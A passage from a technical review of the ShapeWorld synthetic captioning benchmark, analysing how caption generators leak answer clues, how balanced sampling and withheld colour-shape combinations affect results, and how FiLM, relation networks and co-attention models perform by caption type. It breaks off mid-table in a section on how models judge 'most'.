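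CNN+LSTM:Mult and HCA-par have fairly similar sensitivity (d′). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses the same formulas to score models that judge whether two images show the same animal, counts a d′ of 0.5 as weak and 1.0 as moderate. CNN+LSTM:Mult and HCA-par differ mainly in response bias. If each kept its sensitivity but had a neutral threshold, CNN+LSTM:Mult would score about 63% overall and HCA-par about 65%. Most of the gap between their actual scores of 57% and 63% therefore comes from CNN+LSTM:Mult's tendency to answer "false".

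For HCA-par, d′ can also be calculated for each kind of error. It is about 1.1 for random attributes and 0.2 for swapped directions.

These values are rough because the formulas assume that a model applies the same threshold to every caption. CNN+LSTM:Mult's threshold plainly depends on the wording, since the model accepts 45% of the true captions with full descriptions but 4% of those with hypernyms.

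Such habits persisted in larger models. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 language model that also takes images. On two sets of closely matched captions, it answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was right for only about half. They also report paired accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers both members of a matched pair correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

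### One object

OneShape was the easiest dataset. The co-attention models HCA-par and HCA-alt reached 90% and 92% on training scenes, compared with 81% for CNN+LSTM:Mult and 51% for LSTM-only.

True hypernym captions should be easier than full descriptions, because a model only has to check the colour to accept "There is a red shape", but has to check both the colour and the shape to accept "There is a red square". But CNN+LSTM:Mult accepts only 52% of the hypernym captions, compared with 95% of the full descriptions.

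Kuhnle and Copestake do not explain this, but the model may have treated "red square" as a single label. The wording alone is probably not the cause, because LSTM-only accepts every hypernym caption.

HCA-par accepts 98% of the full descriptions and 96% of the hypernym captions, as one would expect if it had learned the words separately. Its results on the test scenes, which contain combinations of shape and colour withheld from training, support the same interpretation. It accepts 82% of the hypernym captions and 73% of the full descriptions there, so it does better on the captions that require less. On the same scenes, CNN+LSTM:Mult accepts 30% of the hypernym captions and 57% of the full descriptions.

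Neither model does well on the new combinations. Scores on full descriptions fall from 98% to 73%, a large drop for such a mild test. But HCA-par's overall test score is 78%, so it can apply some of what it has learned to unfamiliar pairs.

A single row of the test-scene results can also be misleading. CNN+LSTM:Mult rejects 70% of the captions with a changed shape on training scenes and 82% on test scenes, but its acceptance of true full descriptions falls from 95% to 57%. The model is more likely to answer "false" on test scenes, so the higher rejection rate is not evidence that it is better at shapes when the combinations are new.

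All three models with access to the image did better on colour than on shape. On training scenes, each rejected 100% of the captions with a changed colour but only 60% to 73% of those with a changed shape. HCA-par rejected only 87% of the captions in which both were changed, fewer than when only the colour was changed. This is probably because of the way the generator drops words. If it changes "red circle" to "green cross" and then drops the colour, the caption becomes "There is a cross", and the model has to rely on shape, its weaker attribute. A caption in which only the colour is wrong can't lose its colour word, because it would then be true. This explanation is again an inference, but it fits the results and the generator's design.

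### Several objects

On MultiShape, CNN+LSTM:Mult has the best overall test score of the four models, at 72%. LSTM-only gets 67% without the image, so the image appears to add five points at most.

The models' results look worse when broken down by type of caption. The next table gives the share of captions each model accepts on the test scenes, which have six objects each.

| Type of caption | LSTM-only | CNN+LSTM:Mult | HCA-par | HCA-alt |
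|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 54% | 65% | 53% |
| False: random attribute | 32% | 21% | 32% | 22% |
| False: random attribute from another object in the scene | 0% | 5% | 21% | 5% |

The last row tests binding, because the wrong colour or shape in each caption belongs to a distractor object. CNN+LSTM:Mult and HCA-alt both reject 95% of these captions, so they appear to be excellent at binding.

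LSTM-only rejects all of them. It has no image, so it cannot be binding anything, and something in the wording must reveal that these captions are false. The next section explains how a generator can leave such clues. The gap between true and false captions accepted is 50 points for LSTM-only, 49 for CNN+LSTM:Mult, 48 for HCA-alt and 44 for HCA-par. The models given the image did no better than LSTM-only, so their scores on this row are not evidence of binding. On training scenes, only CNN+LSTM:Mult has a larger gap than LSTM-only, by six points.

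With ordinary random attributes, the image does help. The gap is 18 points for LSTM-only and 31 to 33 points for the other three models. But these captions do not always require binding, since the wrong attribute may be absent from the whole scene. On the most cautious reading of MultiShape, the models had learned to check whether a colour or shape appears somewhere in the picture, but there is no good sign that they had learned to check whether it belongs to the right object.

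Because the wording contained a clue, these scores don't establish whether the models could bind. Even a model that could bind perfectly might have learned to use the clue, and its score would not show which of the two it relied on.

### Quantities

Co-attention made the most difference on quantification. Both HCA models score 78% on the test scenes, against 58% for CNN+LSTM:Mult and 56% for LSTM-only. HCA-par's score does not come from a strong tendency to accept or reject captions, since it accepts 72% of the true ones and rejects 88% of the false ones. CNN+LSTM:Mult rejects the same share of false captions but accepts only 26% of the true ones, so a test with only false captions would not have separated the two models.

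Kuhnle and Copestake nevertheless doubt that the HCA models had fully learned words such as "most" and "two". They suggest that a rough sense of number, or of which group is larger, may be standing in for the exact meaning. Their results for individual words are compatible with this:

| Captions with | HCA-par, training scenes (3, 4, 5 or 7 objects) | Validation (6 objects) | Test (8 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
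| two | 70% | 69% | 62% |
| most | 69% | 68% | 60% |
| the | 59% | 59% | 55% |
| no | 56% | 56% | 51% |
| a | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| all | 47% | 52% | 51% |

Accuracy on "two" and "most" is almost the same with six objects as on training scenes, but eight or nine points lower with eight objects. Accuracy would probably fall like this if the model were estimating roughly, but it might also do so if the model had learned an exact method only for small scenes.

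These figures are inconsistent with HCA-par's overall accuracy on training scenes, which is 76%, higher than its score on any of the six words. An average cannot be higher than all of its parts, so the captions behind these rows must differ from those in the full dataset by more than the quantity word. Kuhnle and Copestake generated a separate set of captions for each row, and they warn that the generator may need to resample when it has to produce a specific kind of caption, because the caption does not apply to the scene. That could have made the separate sets harder, but they do not discuss the mismatch. The comparison of true with false captions is more reliable, because those two rows average to roughly the overall score.

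### Small models, trained briefly

These networks were tiny and had little training, so one could object that their failures may reveal nothing about what such models can learn. Kuhnle and Copestake anticipated part of this objection. They tracked accuracy on the validation scenes and found that learning had essentially levelled off by the halfway point, after at most 2,500 steps.

Their later work shows that levelling off is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained newer and older designs for 100,000 steps. On captions about two objects and a direction, the newer model stayed at about 75% for about 50,000 steps and then began to improve again. Kuhnle found that most models needed 20,000 to 30,000 steps to learn even captions about a single object, though each step used half as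 many examples as in 2017. A run of 5,000 steps could easily have ended on a plateau.

Longer training helped a simple network similar to those of 2017. After 100,000 steps, the network, which combined an image vector with a caption vector, reached 100% on the validation set for captions such as "There is a red square", in scenes with several objects. The datasets differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the improvement. The 2017 scores on MultiShape therefore understate what this kind of network can do.

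On captions about direction, the same plain network reached 81% on validation scenes but only 65% on test scenes, even though each scene contained just two objects. The objection is weaker here, because twenty times as many training steps still did not produce a model that could reliably judge "left" and "above" with unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour.

The 2017 results also give only one figure per model and caption type, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. HCA-alt accepts 92% of the full Spatial descriptions on training scenes, 62% on validation and 100% on test, so some of the variation may be large. The safest findings are the wide contrasts within one model, such as the one between HCA-par's 69% on random attributes and its 36% on swapped directions, which also appears on the validation and test scenes.

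## 2017 to 2021: Why drawing captions evenly from a generator is not enough

Kuhnle and Copestake acknowledged in 2017 that ShapeWorld could not always draw its captions evenly. The program makes the scene before it writes the caption, so it can only use captions that suit the scene. If the experimenter asks for specific captions, such as ones about a red square, many scenes won't suit them and the program has to try again.

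A sample can be even over sentence patterns, sentences, meanings, scenes or answers, but making it even over one usually makes it uneven over another, and more computing time would not solve this. If the unevenness correlates with the right answer, a model can use it to guess.

### Even over what?

If a scene has five objects, each equally likely to be any of the 56 combinations of ShapeWorld's eight shapes and seven colours, the chance that none is red is (6/7)⁵, or 46%. "There is a red shape" is therefore true of 54% of such scenes. More specific captions are true much less often.

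| Caption | Calculation | Scenes in which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| There is a red shape. | 1 − (6/7)⁵ | 54% |
| There is a square. | 1 − (7/8)⁵ | 49% |
| There is a red square. | 1 − (55/56)⁵ | 9% |
| There is a red square and a blue circle. | 1 − 2(55/56)⁵ + (54/56)⁵ | 0.6% |

If the caption also puts the red square to the left of the blue circle, it is true of only about 0.3% of scenes.

Suppose a program draws scenes and captions independently. It has 71 possible captions, of which 7 name only a colour, 8 name only a shape and 56 name both. If it draws evenly from these, 79% of the captions it produces name both, and only 18% of the total are true. A baseline that never sees the scenes can score 83% by answering "true" to captions that name only a colour and "false" to the rest.

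Even after false captions are discarded until half of the remaining ones are true, about 87% of the false captions still name both a colour and a shape, compared with 39% of the true ones. A model can therefore score 74% without the image by answering "false" to captions that name both and "true" to all others.

| How the program draws captions | Captions that name colour and shape | True captions | Best caption-only score |
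|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all 71 | 79% | 18% | 83% |
| Evenly from the three patterns | 33% | 37% | 65% |
| Evenly from all 71, then equal numbers of true and false | 63% | 50% | 74% |
| Evenly from the three patterns, with equal numbers of true and false in each | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last method removes the clue, and to use it the tester has to know in advance that the number of details in a caption matters.

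The mix of captions also depends on whether the generator draws evenly from sentences or from meanings. Kuhnle's thesis lists eight sentences that ShapeWorld can generate about a red square. Two mention only the colour ("A shape is red"), two mention only the shape, and four mention both ("There is a red square", "A red shape is a square"). Captions that mention both make up half the total if the generator draws evenly from the eight sentences, but only a third if it draws evenly from the three meanings, because those four sentences mean the same thing. In the thesis data the share was 60%, and nothing about coloured shapes makes any of these figures the right one.

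### The clue in the MultiShape captions

The number of details probably also explains the odd result on MultiShape, where the caption-only baseline rejected every false caption that used a colour or shape from another object in the scene.

In a scene with a red circle and a yellow cross, the program might take "yellow" from the cross to make a false caption about the circle. It cannot write "There is a yellow shape", because that is true, so it has to name the shape as well, as in "There is a yellow circle". Every false caption made this way therefore names both a colour and a shape, whereas a true caption may name only one of them.

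A model that rejects all full descriptions and accepts everything else would reject all the borrowed-attribute captions and accept only the more general of the true ones. Kuhnle and Copestake do not offer this explanation, but it fits the baseline's other results. The baseline accepted about half of the true captions, and between 32% and 42% of the false captions with a random attribute, which can be general ("There is a cyan shape"). Its overall score was about 50% on OneShape, where there is no second object to borrow from, and 62% to 67% on MultiShape.

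If this is right, the clue came from a check the program needs, which ensures that false captions are actually false, rather than from careless sampling.

### Scene first or caption first

When a caption does not suit a scene, the program can discard either one.

If the program found true captions by discarding any that were false of the scene, it would favour captions that are easy to satisfy. At least two shapes are red in 15% of five-object scenes, but only 0.3% contain two red squares. The true captions with "two" would therefore nearly always be general ones, and a caption about two red squares would almost certainly be false.

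Discarding scenes until one fits the caption keeps the captions even, but it takes many attempts and skews the images toward scenes with more objects. The program would need about 12 attempts on average to find a five-object scene with a red square, and about 165 to find one with both a red square and a blue circle. A single object has a 1.8% chance of being a red square, while five objects have an 8.6% chance of including one. If a program drew MultiShape's training sizes (one, two, three or five objects) evenly and kept trying until "There is a red square" was true, 45% of the images it kept would have five objects and only 9% would have one. The images used when the caption is false would still be spread almost evenly over the four sizes. An image-only model could then score 62% by answering "true" for every image with three or more objects.

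Kuhnle writes that making the scene first tends to leave clues in the language, while making the caption first tends to leave them in the images. CLEVR makes the scene first, and the thesis gives COG as an example of the other order. COG is an artificial dataset from *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018), in which a model follows an instruction about a sequence of images and has to remember what it saw earlier. Starting from the language lets the program build a scene that illustrates the sentence unambiguously, but the scenes are more contrived.

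ShapeWorld generates the scene before the caption, partly because this matches formal semantics, in which one judges a sentence against a given state of the world. Kuhnle's other main reason is that captions about coloured shapes have few parts, so they can be unbalanced in only a limited number of ways. A scene involves many more decisions, and a program that built scenes to fit captions could leave subtle traces in any of them. Starting with the scene seems sensible for a test of language, provided that someone then checks the captions for clues to the answer.

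### Deciding the form of the caption in advance

To limit the scene's influence on the caption, the thesis version of ShapeWorld chooses the sentence structure and the number or spatial relation before it uses the scene. It also decides beforehand whether the caption will be false and, if so, which part to change. It takes only the colour and shape words from the scene.

Without this step, the captions would reflect whatever is common in the images. Kuhnle gives the example that small numbers would appear with specific descriptions, such as "one red square", and large numbers with general ones, such as "four shapes".

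Choosing the number first does not create scenes with four red squares, so for captions about quantities, the program also changes how it draws the scenes. Each time it uses a colour or shape, it makes that colour or shape more likely for the next object. This produces more groups of similar objects that words such as "three" and "most" can describe. Kuhnle gives up evenness within individual scenes to get more useful captions.

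The program also removes another clue by rejecting captions that are true or false whatever the image shows. These include tautologies, such as "A square is a square", and contradictions, such as "A square is a red circle", which the program gets if it starts with "A square is a red square" and changes the second shape. A blind baseline can learn to judge all such captions correctly. If they made up 10% of the data and the baseline could only guess at the rest, it would score 55%.

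This filter checks for repeated colours and shapes, but not for every logical consequence of a caption. By default, it also allows redundant words. For example, if every square in a scene is red, a model can ignore "red" in "a red square" and still be right.

### Discarding what is too common

Rejection sampling is a more general remedy. The program generates more data than it needs and discards some of whatever is too common. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, give a rule for evening out any property that the experimenter can measure. The program keeps each new example with probability

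(p_min + ε) / (p + ε)

where p is how often the example's value of that property occurs, and p_min is how often the rarest value occurs. A larger ε makes the process faster but the result less even.

In the example with 71 captions, 18% of the pairs are true. To balance true and false answers overall, with ε at zero, the program keeps every true pair and about 21% of the false ones. A caption-only model can score 74% on the resulting set. To balance the answers within each of the three patterns, the program must discard about 73% of the pairs it generates, including 94% of the false full descriptions.

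In CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues used rejection sampling to make the answers approximately even within each of 90 question families, which are sets of questions built from the same template. This worked for questions about an object's colour, size, shape or material. A text-only network scored close to 12.5% on colour, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours, and was also at chance on the other three.

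Balancing the answers worked less well for questions about whether an object exists. "Yes" and "no" were equally common overall, but the text-only network scored 60%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the answer is more likely to be "no" when a question has more adjectives, as in "large red cube" instead of "red cube". Questions in one family can have different numbers of adjectives, so balancing the answers across the whole family does not remove this clue, which is the same problem as with the 71 captions.

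Counting questions were harder still to balance. Valid answers run from zero to ten, but each image has only three to ten objects and each question asks about a subset of them, so large answers are hard to produce. The sampler pushed the answers towards an even spread but did not enforce one. Always giving the most common answer scored 35%, and the text-only network scored 42%.

Rejection sampling can also discard most of what a generator produces. *GQA* (2019) describes a generator that produces questions about real images from a list of what each image contains. It produced more than 22 million questions, and the balanced dataset keeps 1.7 million of them, or about 8%. The balancing makes answers more evenly distributed within each group of questions, including open questions.

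### How the withheld combinations gave answers away

The thesis data had a leak that none of these methods could fix. Kuhnle withheld 13 combinations, including the red square, from the training images, but they could still appear in false training captions, for example when the program changed "red circle" to "red square". A training caption such as "There is a red square" was therefore always false.

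The validation scenes followed the same rules as the training scenes. In the validation set for simple captions about one object, 7.5% of the captions named a withheld combination. With equal numbers of true and false captions, a model can use the leak as follows:

| Captions | Share of the set | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, naming a withheld combination | 7.5% | "false" | 7.5% |
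| Other false captions | 42.5% | "true" | 0% |
| True captions | 50% | "true" | 50% |
| Total | 100% | | 57.5% |

The caption-only baseline scored about 60% on most of the thesis datasets, and it got every caption in that 7.5% right. As Kuhnle concluded, the leak therefore accounts for most of the baseline's advantage over guessing.

Captions that joined two statements with a word such as "and" or "or" had more chances to name a withheld combination, and 14.5% of them did. The baseline was right about 88% of these. Always answering "false" would not get them all right, because "There is a red square or a circle is green" is true if there is a green circle. On the other datasets, the baseline never scored above 62%.

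The image-only baseline usually scored at chance and never above 55%. Its best result was on captions such as "The left square is red", which require exactly two squares. It got 65% of the false captions right but only 50% of the true ones, and Kuhnle suggests that some arrangements of objects made a true caption less likely. The captions alone revealed more about the correct answer than the images alone did, as one would expect when a program makes the scene before the caption.

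Kuhnle concludes that the safeguards largely worked. That is fair for the ordinary validation scores, since a clue that adds ten points cannot explain a score of 97% on simple captions. The leak is a much bigger problem for the test of new combinations.

The test scenes given to the models included the withheld combinations, but the models' accuracy on captions that named a withheld combination was only 28% to 30%. Kuhnle attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the models had adapted too closely to the combinations in the training data.

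Answering "false" every time would score 50% if half of these captions were true, and 28% to 30% if 70% to 72% of them were. The higher proportion is plausible because the generator writes true captions about the objects in the scene, while a false caption names a withheld combination only when a change happens to produce one. The thesis does not give the proportion, but one would expect a low score from models that rejected these captions whatever the image showed, since they had been rewarded for doing so throughout training.

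The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could combine "red" and "square". A model might be able to combine them and still have learned to answer "false" to "red square".

The same doubt applies to a follow-up experiment. Kuhnle increased the number of withheld combinations from six to thirteen, mostly by withholding more pentagons and grey shapes. The FiLM model's test accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, while its validation accuracy stayed at 99%. The fall came mainly from captions with "pentagon" or "grey", which the model increasingly judged false. Seeing fewer combinations could have made the model worse at generalising, but the change also gave it more phrases that were always false in training.

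If a tester withholds red squares from the training images, the caption "There is a red square" is always false in training, even if true and false captions are equally common overall. A model can therefore learn to reject the phrase "red square". Testers can prevent this by also keeping the withheld combinations out of the false training captions. The phrase would then be new at test time, and the model would have no reason from training to reject it.

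### Evidence from other generators

Research on other kinds of generated data suggests that a model can do well on a generator's usual output without learning the general rule.

Shin and colleagues studied a model that writes programs for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The model receives five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program runs, and has to work out the program. It had trained on randomly generated examples and scored 73.5% on the usual test set. When Shin and colleagues kept the test programs but generated new grids, spreading features such as the proportion of walls and the number of markers as evenly as possible, accuracy fell to 27.9%.

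The model also failed on some very easy programs. It scored 99.2% on programs from the usual test set that contained only actions, such as moving and turning, but 16% on new programs with just one action. Every program in the original data had at least two actions, including at least one move, and the model had apparently come to depend on such regularities.

Training on the more even grids raised accuracy by 42 to 69 points on 12 test sets with particular proportions of walls and markers. The benefit was less clear on 36 exercises written for students, where the model trained on even grids solved 7 and the original model solved 4. After both were also trained with varying numbers of example grids, the first solved 11 and the original solved 12. Varying the number of examples therefore helped more on these exercises than evening out the grids. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their method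 depends on a person choosing the right features to even out. In *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, Suh and Timen (2020) found that other program-writing models also do poorly on data distributed differently from their training examples. They judged the existing corrections insufficient and proposed an adversarial method for controlling the bias in the training data.

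Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, compared two ways of sampling training examples evenly. Their models translate questions, such as requests for hotels that allow pets, into database queries. A generator supplied 5.8 million training examples, but these had only 251 underlying structures, or templates. To choose a training set, Oren and colleagues gave each template a weight of p^α, where p is its share of all the examples. Setting α to 1 makes every example equally likely to be drawn, so the common templates dominate, while setting it to 0 makes every template equally likely.

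For the 71 captions, the share of full descriptions is 79% at α = 1, 58% at α = 0.5, and 33% at α = 0.

Oren and colleagues tested the models on human-written questions with templates that were absent from training. Training on 5,000 generated examples gave 22.2% accuracy when every example was equally likely to be drawn and 41.4% when every template was. A million examples drawn the first way gave 37.7%, which is 3.7 points below the template result despite using 200 times as much generated data. That gap is only a little larger than the standard deviation of either score across training runs. Sampling evenly over smaller parts of the queries gave 27.0% from 5,000 examples. These results show that the choice of what to sample evenly can matter more than the amount of data, but they concern training on text, so they don't show how best to sample captions for a test.

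Even a well-balanced test can be too easy if it has the same mix of combinations as the training data. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, and recorded the rules that produced each one. They call the individual rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. In a caption, "red" and "square" would be atoms and "red square" a compound. In a good test of composition, each atom should be about as common in the test data as in the training data, but the mix of compounds should differ as much as possible.

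They measure the difference with

D = 1 − Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

where p and q are the shares of each atom or compound in the training and test data. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes it matter much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than exactly how often.

All three models that Keysers and colleagues tested scored more than 95% when the data were divided at random into training and test sets. When the researchers made the compounds in the two sets as different as they could, while keeping D for the atoms at 0.02 or less, every model's average score was below 20%. The questions came from the same generator in both cases. The researchers had also guarded against simple clues by spreading the questions evenly over levels of complexity and choosing at random whether the answer to each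 yes/no question would be "yes" or "no".

By this standard, ShapeWorld's test of new combinations has another weakness. Training pentagons come in only three colours, while semicircles come in all seven. If the program draws evenly from the 43 colour-shape combinations left for training, pentagons make up 7% of the training objects and semicircles 16%. A model that does badly on red pentagons may have trouble with the new combination, or it may have seen too few pentagons.

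Richer scenes make all of this harder to control. CLEVR's shapes, colours, sizes and materials combine into 96 kinds of object, which form 9,216 ordered pairs. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which reports on more than 5,000 trained vision models, notes that the field still has no standard way to run such tests and that existing methods often use easier conditions to handle the growing number of combinations.

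## 2018 to 2020: Models that did well on CLEVR, tested one caption type at a time

By the end of 2017, the best models had passed the human score of 92.6% on CLEVR. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) reported 95.5% for a "relation network", which compares parts of the image in pairs. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reported 97.7% for a network that uses the question to adjust how it processes the image. The two designs are very different but scored similarly. Kuhnle trained such models on one type of ShapeWorld caption at a time to look for differences in what they could learn.

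### Five ways to combine an image with a caption

The five models in the thesis all turn the image into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, with 128 numbers in each cell, and the caption into a single list of numbers. They differ in how they combine the two:

- The **plain network** summarises the whole image first and only then joins it to the caption.
- **Stacked attention** uses the caption to weight the cells, and does so twice.
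- The **multimodal core** attaches the caption to every cell, processes each cell separately and adds up the results.
- The **relation network** does the same with every pair of cells.
- **FiLM** uses the caption to rescale the image features.

The relation network computes

answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

where oᵢ and oⱼ are two cells, q is the caption, and the sum runs over all pairs. The small network g examines one pair at a time, and f turns the total into an answer. With 64 cells there are 4,096 pairs. Santoro and colleagues argue that this structure builds in the ability to compute relations, so that the network does not have to learn it.

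FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, works on feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly some visual pattern is present in each cell. From the caption it computes two numbers for each map, γ and β, and replaces every value F in that map with

γF + β

Suppose one map responds to red and another to green. For "There is a red square", the network could set γ to 3 for the red map and to 0 for the green one, which switches the green map off. The caption directly selects only features, but this makes the places that have them stand out. FiLM does this four times, and each time it also uses convolution to mix every cell with its immediate neighbours. The scaling (γ) matters far more than the shift (β). When Perez and colleagues replaced γ in a trained model with its average value, accuracy on CLEVR fell by 65.4 points, compared with 1.0 point when they did the same to β.

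Both FiLM and the relation network also attach a coordinate map, which turned out to be important. It gives each cell two extra numbers for its horizontal and vertical position.

Kuhnle kept the other parts of the five models the same, with small exceptions. For example, the relation network received a shorter caption vector because it has to process a copy of it with every pair. For each type of caption, he generated 500,000 training examples and trained each model three times, for 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The scores below are averages over the three runs, on new scenes that follow the same rules as the training scenes.

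Standardising the models' settings lowered FiLM's score on CLEVR but raised the relation network's. With image features from a network trained on photographs, FiLM scored about 96% with its original settings and 88% with the shared ones. Kuhnle's version of the relation network did no better with its original settings than the plain network, which scored 56% to 58%, but with the shared settings it was among four models that scored between 83% and 88%.

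### Accuracy by type of caption

| Type of caption | Example | FiLM | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object described | There is a red square. | 97% | 97% |
| Two objects described | A square exists besides a green shape. | 87% | 87% |
| Logical connective | There is a square or a circle is green. | 73–74% | 73–74% |
| Number | At most four shapes are red. | 89–90% | 89–90% |
| Fraction | Less than half the shapes are green. | 83–84% | 88% |
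| Same or different | A square is the same colour as a circle. | 72–76% | 91% |
| Explicit spatial relation | A square is to the left of a circle. | 77% | 74% |
| Relation that picks out an object | The leftmost square is red. | 97% | 97% |

The designs were about equally accurate on the first three caption types. Even the plain network reached 92% to 93% on captions about one object, 87% on captions about two and 69% on captions with logical connectives. Accuracy varied by connective, from about 80% for "and" to 65% for "if and only if".

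Captions about numbers separated the models more clearly. The plain network scored 72%, and stacked attention was about six points behind the leaders. When every caption stated an exact number, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. A model can often judge "at most four" correctly from a rough estimate, but to judge "exactly four" it has to distinguish four objects from five.

The gap between the last two rows is odd. A model has to compare positions to judge either "A square is to the left of a circle" or "The leftmost square is red", but the best score was 77% on the first type of caption and 97% on the second. FiLM and the relation network could evidently compare positions, so something else about the explicit captions must have been difficult.

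### Two descriptions, or two shapes?

Kuhnle concludes that all the models had trouble with captions that describe two objects. The captions with "besides" support this, because they involve no spatial relation and still cost the models ten points. But FiLM's results for different wordings, from the thesis and from the spatial study by Kuhnle and Copestake, point to a narrower problem:

| Type of caption | Objects described only by colour | Objects described only by shape |
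|---|---|---|
| One object | 100% | 95% |
| Two objects, "besides" | 100% | 75% |
| Two objects, logical connective | 99% | 58% |
| Two objects, explicit spatial relation | 95% | 66% |

FiLM could handle two descriptions, even with "or" and "if", as long as it only needed to recognise colours. It had trouble when it needed to recognise two shapes. Difficulty recognising individual shapes is not enough to explain this. If FiLM classified each of two shapes correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get both right about 90% of the time, well above the 75% it scored on the "besides" captions.

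Even this narrower account doesn't explain all the results. Some of the easy spatial captions name two shapes, such as "The square farthest from the triangle is red". FiLM was wrong on only 3% of all the easy spatial captions, so it probably did well on most of those that name two shapes. Unlike in the explicit captions, "the triangle" in these always refers to the only triangle in the scene, which may have made them easier. Kuhnle and Copestake left the question to future research.

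### Which parts of the models help with "left" and "above"

FiLM and the relation network did best on spatial captions and were the only models with coordinate maps. Kuhnle and Copestake therefore added the maps to the other models and removed them from these two.

The multimodal core and the relation network did equally well with the coordinate maps and equally badly without them. The two differ mainly in that the multimodal core processes single cells and the relation network processes pairs, so comparing pairs gave no advantage on spatial captions. The coordinates also helped stacked attention on captions such as "The left square is red", where it rose to 91%, but not on explicit relations.

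Comparing pairs may still be useful. The relation network scored 91% on captions about whether two objects have the same shape or colour, at least 15 points more than any other model. FiLM also had coordinates but scored lower, so coordinates alone cannot explain the difference. Santoro and colleagues may have been right about some relations but wrong about the spatial ones.

FiLM's accuracy barely changed without its coordinate maps. Its convolutions also provide information about position, because each one combines a cell with its neighbours, and four in a row reach across most of the grid. Adding convolutions to the multimodal core helped only when the core also used the caption to rescale the features, as FiLM does. With both changes, the multimodal core did about four points better on explicit relations than it had with coordinates.

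The same combination almost worked for the plain network. When Kuhnle also let the caption influence the image features before the network summarised them, the network reached about 70% on explicit relations and 93% to 94% on the other two spatial types. Bringing in the caption earlier had no effect by itself.

Results on CLEVR had shown little of this. When Perez and colleagues removed both the coordinate maps and the mixing of neighbouring cells from FiLM, it still scored 95.3%. They concluded that a single cell of their image features, which came from a network trained on photographs, already contained enough spatial information. If so, testing FiLM on CLEVR without these parts cannot show what they contribute.

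### Mixed training data and simpler captions first

In an earlier study, Kuhnle and colleagues found almost the opposite about FiLM. They trained it for 100,000 steps with close to its original settings, on scenes whose objects did not overlap.

| Type of caption | Earlier study | Thesis comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connectives | 99.9% | 73–74% |
| Numbers | 99.6% | 89–90% |
| Fractions | 97.7% | 83–84% |
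| "The left square is red" and similar | 52.9% | 97% |
| "The leftmost square is red" and similar | 50.8% | 97% |

FiLM also scored 50.6% on a dataset that combined explicit spatial relations with comparisons of size, shade, shape and colour. So it learned the logical captions almost perfectly but learned essentially nothing about relations.

These results weaken the conclusion about two shapes. A version of FiLM that scores 99.9% on logical captions must be able to handle two shapes in one sentence, so the difficulty in the thesis comes from how Kuhnle configured and trained the models there, not from FiLM's basic design. Overlapping objects can't explain much of the difference, since removing them in the thesis raised scores on logical captions by at most four points.

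Kuhnle attributes the reversal partly to the different settings and partly to an older version of ShapeWorld, which produced a slightly different mix of data. He warns that the scores in the thesis "are best understood comparatively", relative to others from the same set-up, and not as absolute measures of what a model can do. That seems right, and it means these experiments can't support an unqualified claim such as "FiLM cannot understand *left*".

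The mix of training data had a surprisingly strong effect. FiLM learned nothing from the combined relational dataset alone, but it learned those captions when Kuhnle and colleagues added simple captions, logical captions, and captions about numbers and fractions. They then tried adding only spatial captions about scenes with two objects. Accuracy rose to about 95% when the training data had equal amounts of easy and hard captions, but stayed at chance when 45% or 60% of the captions were easy. They report no repeated runs for these mixtures, so this sharp difference may be partly luck.

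Starting with the easy captions was more reliable. Kuhnle and colleagues trained FiLM on the two-object scenes for 100,000 steps, then on the hard captions for another 100,000. It reached about 85% in the first stage, passed 85% on the hard captions within 20,000 steps of the switch, and ended at about 95%. The method also worked when they added negated relations, for which mixing had failed. This model trained for twice as many steps in total, but the extra training alone is unlikely to explain such a fast improvement after the switch.

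Small changes to the pictures also affected accuracy. On captions about numbers, FiLM scored 99.6% when objects never overlapped and 55.2% when up to a quarter of a shape could be hidden. With image features from a network trained on photographs, which had worked well on CLEVR, FiLM scored only between 65% and 70% on captions as simple as "There is a red square".

Kuhnle and colleagues take this as a warning that large, mixed datasets may fail to teach a skill only because the proportions are wrong. They showed this for one model and a few mixtures, but the result is a good reason not to treat a failure after one training run as proof that a model can't learn the skill.

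### "Most" as a psychology experiment

A high score also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. Kuhnle and Copestake studied this for the word "most" by adapting an experiment in which psychologists showed people yellow and blue dots for a fifth of a second and asked whether most of the dots were yellow.

There are at least two ways to judge whether most shapes are red without counting them exactly. One is to estimate how many shapes are red and how many aren't, then compare the two. The other is to pair each red shape with one that isn't red and see which kind is left over. Both give the same answer if done perfectly, but they should go wrong in different scenes. Estimating gets harder as the two numbers get closer, while pairing gets harder when the red shapes are all on one side of the image, far from their partners.

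Kuhnle and Copestake trained FiLM on ordinary ShapeWorld captions about quantities, where it reached 98.9%. For the test, they generated scenes with only two kinds of object, such as red squares and blue squares. They varied the ratio and placed the objects either at random, in mixed pairs, or in two separate groups. They captioned the scenes with claims that more than half or less than half the shapes were of one kind.

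| Arrangement | 1:2 | 2:3 | 3:4 | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 85% |
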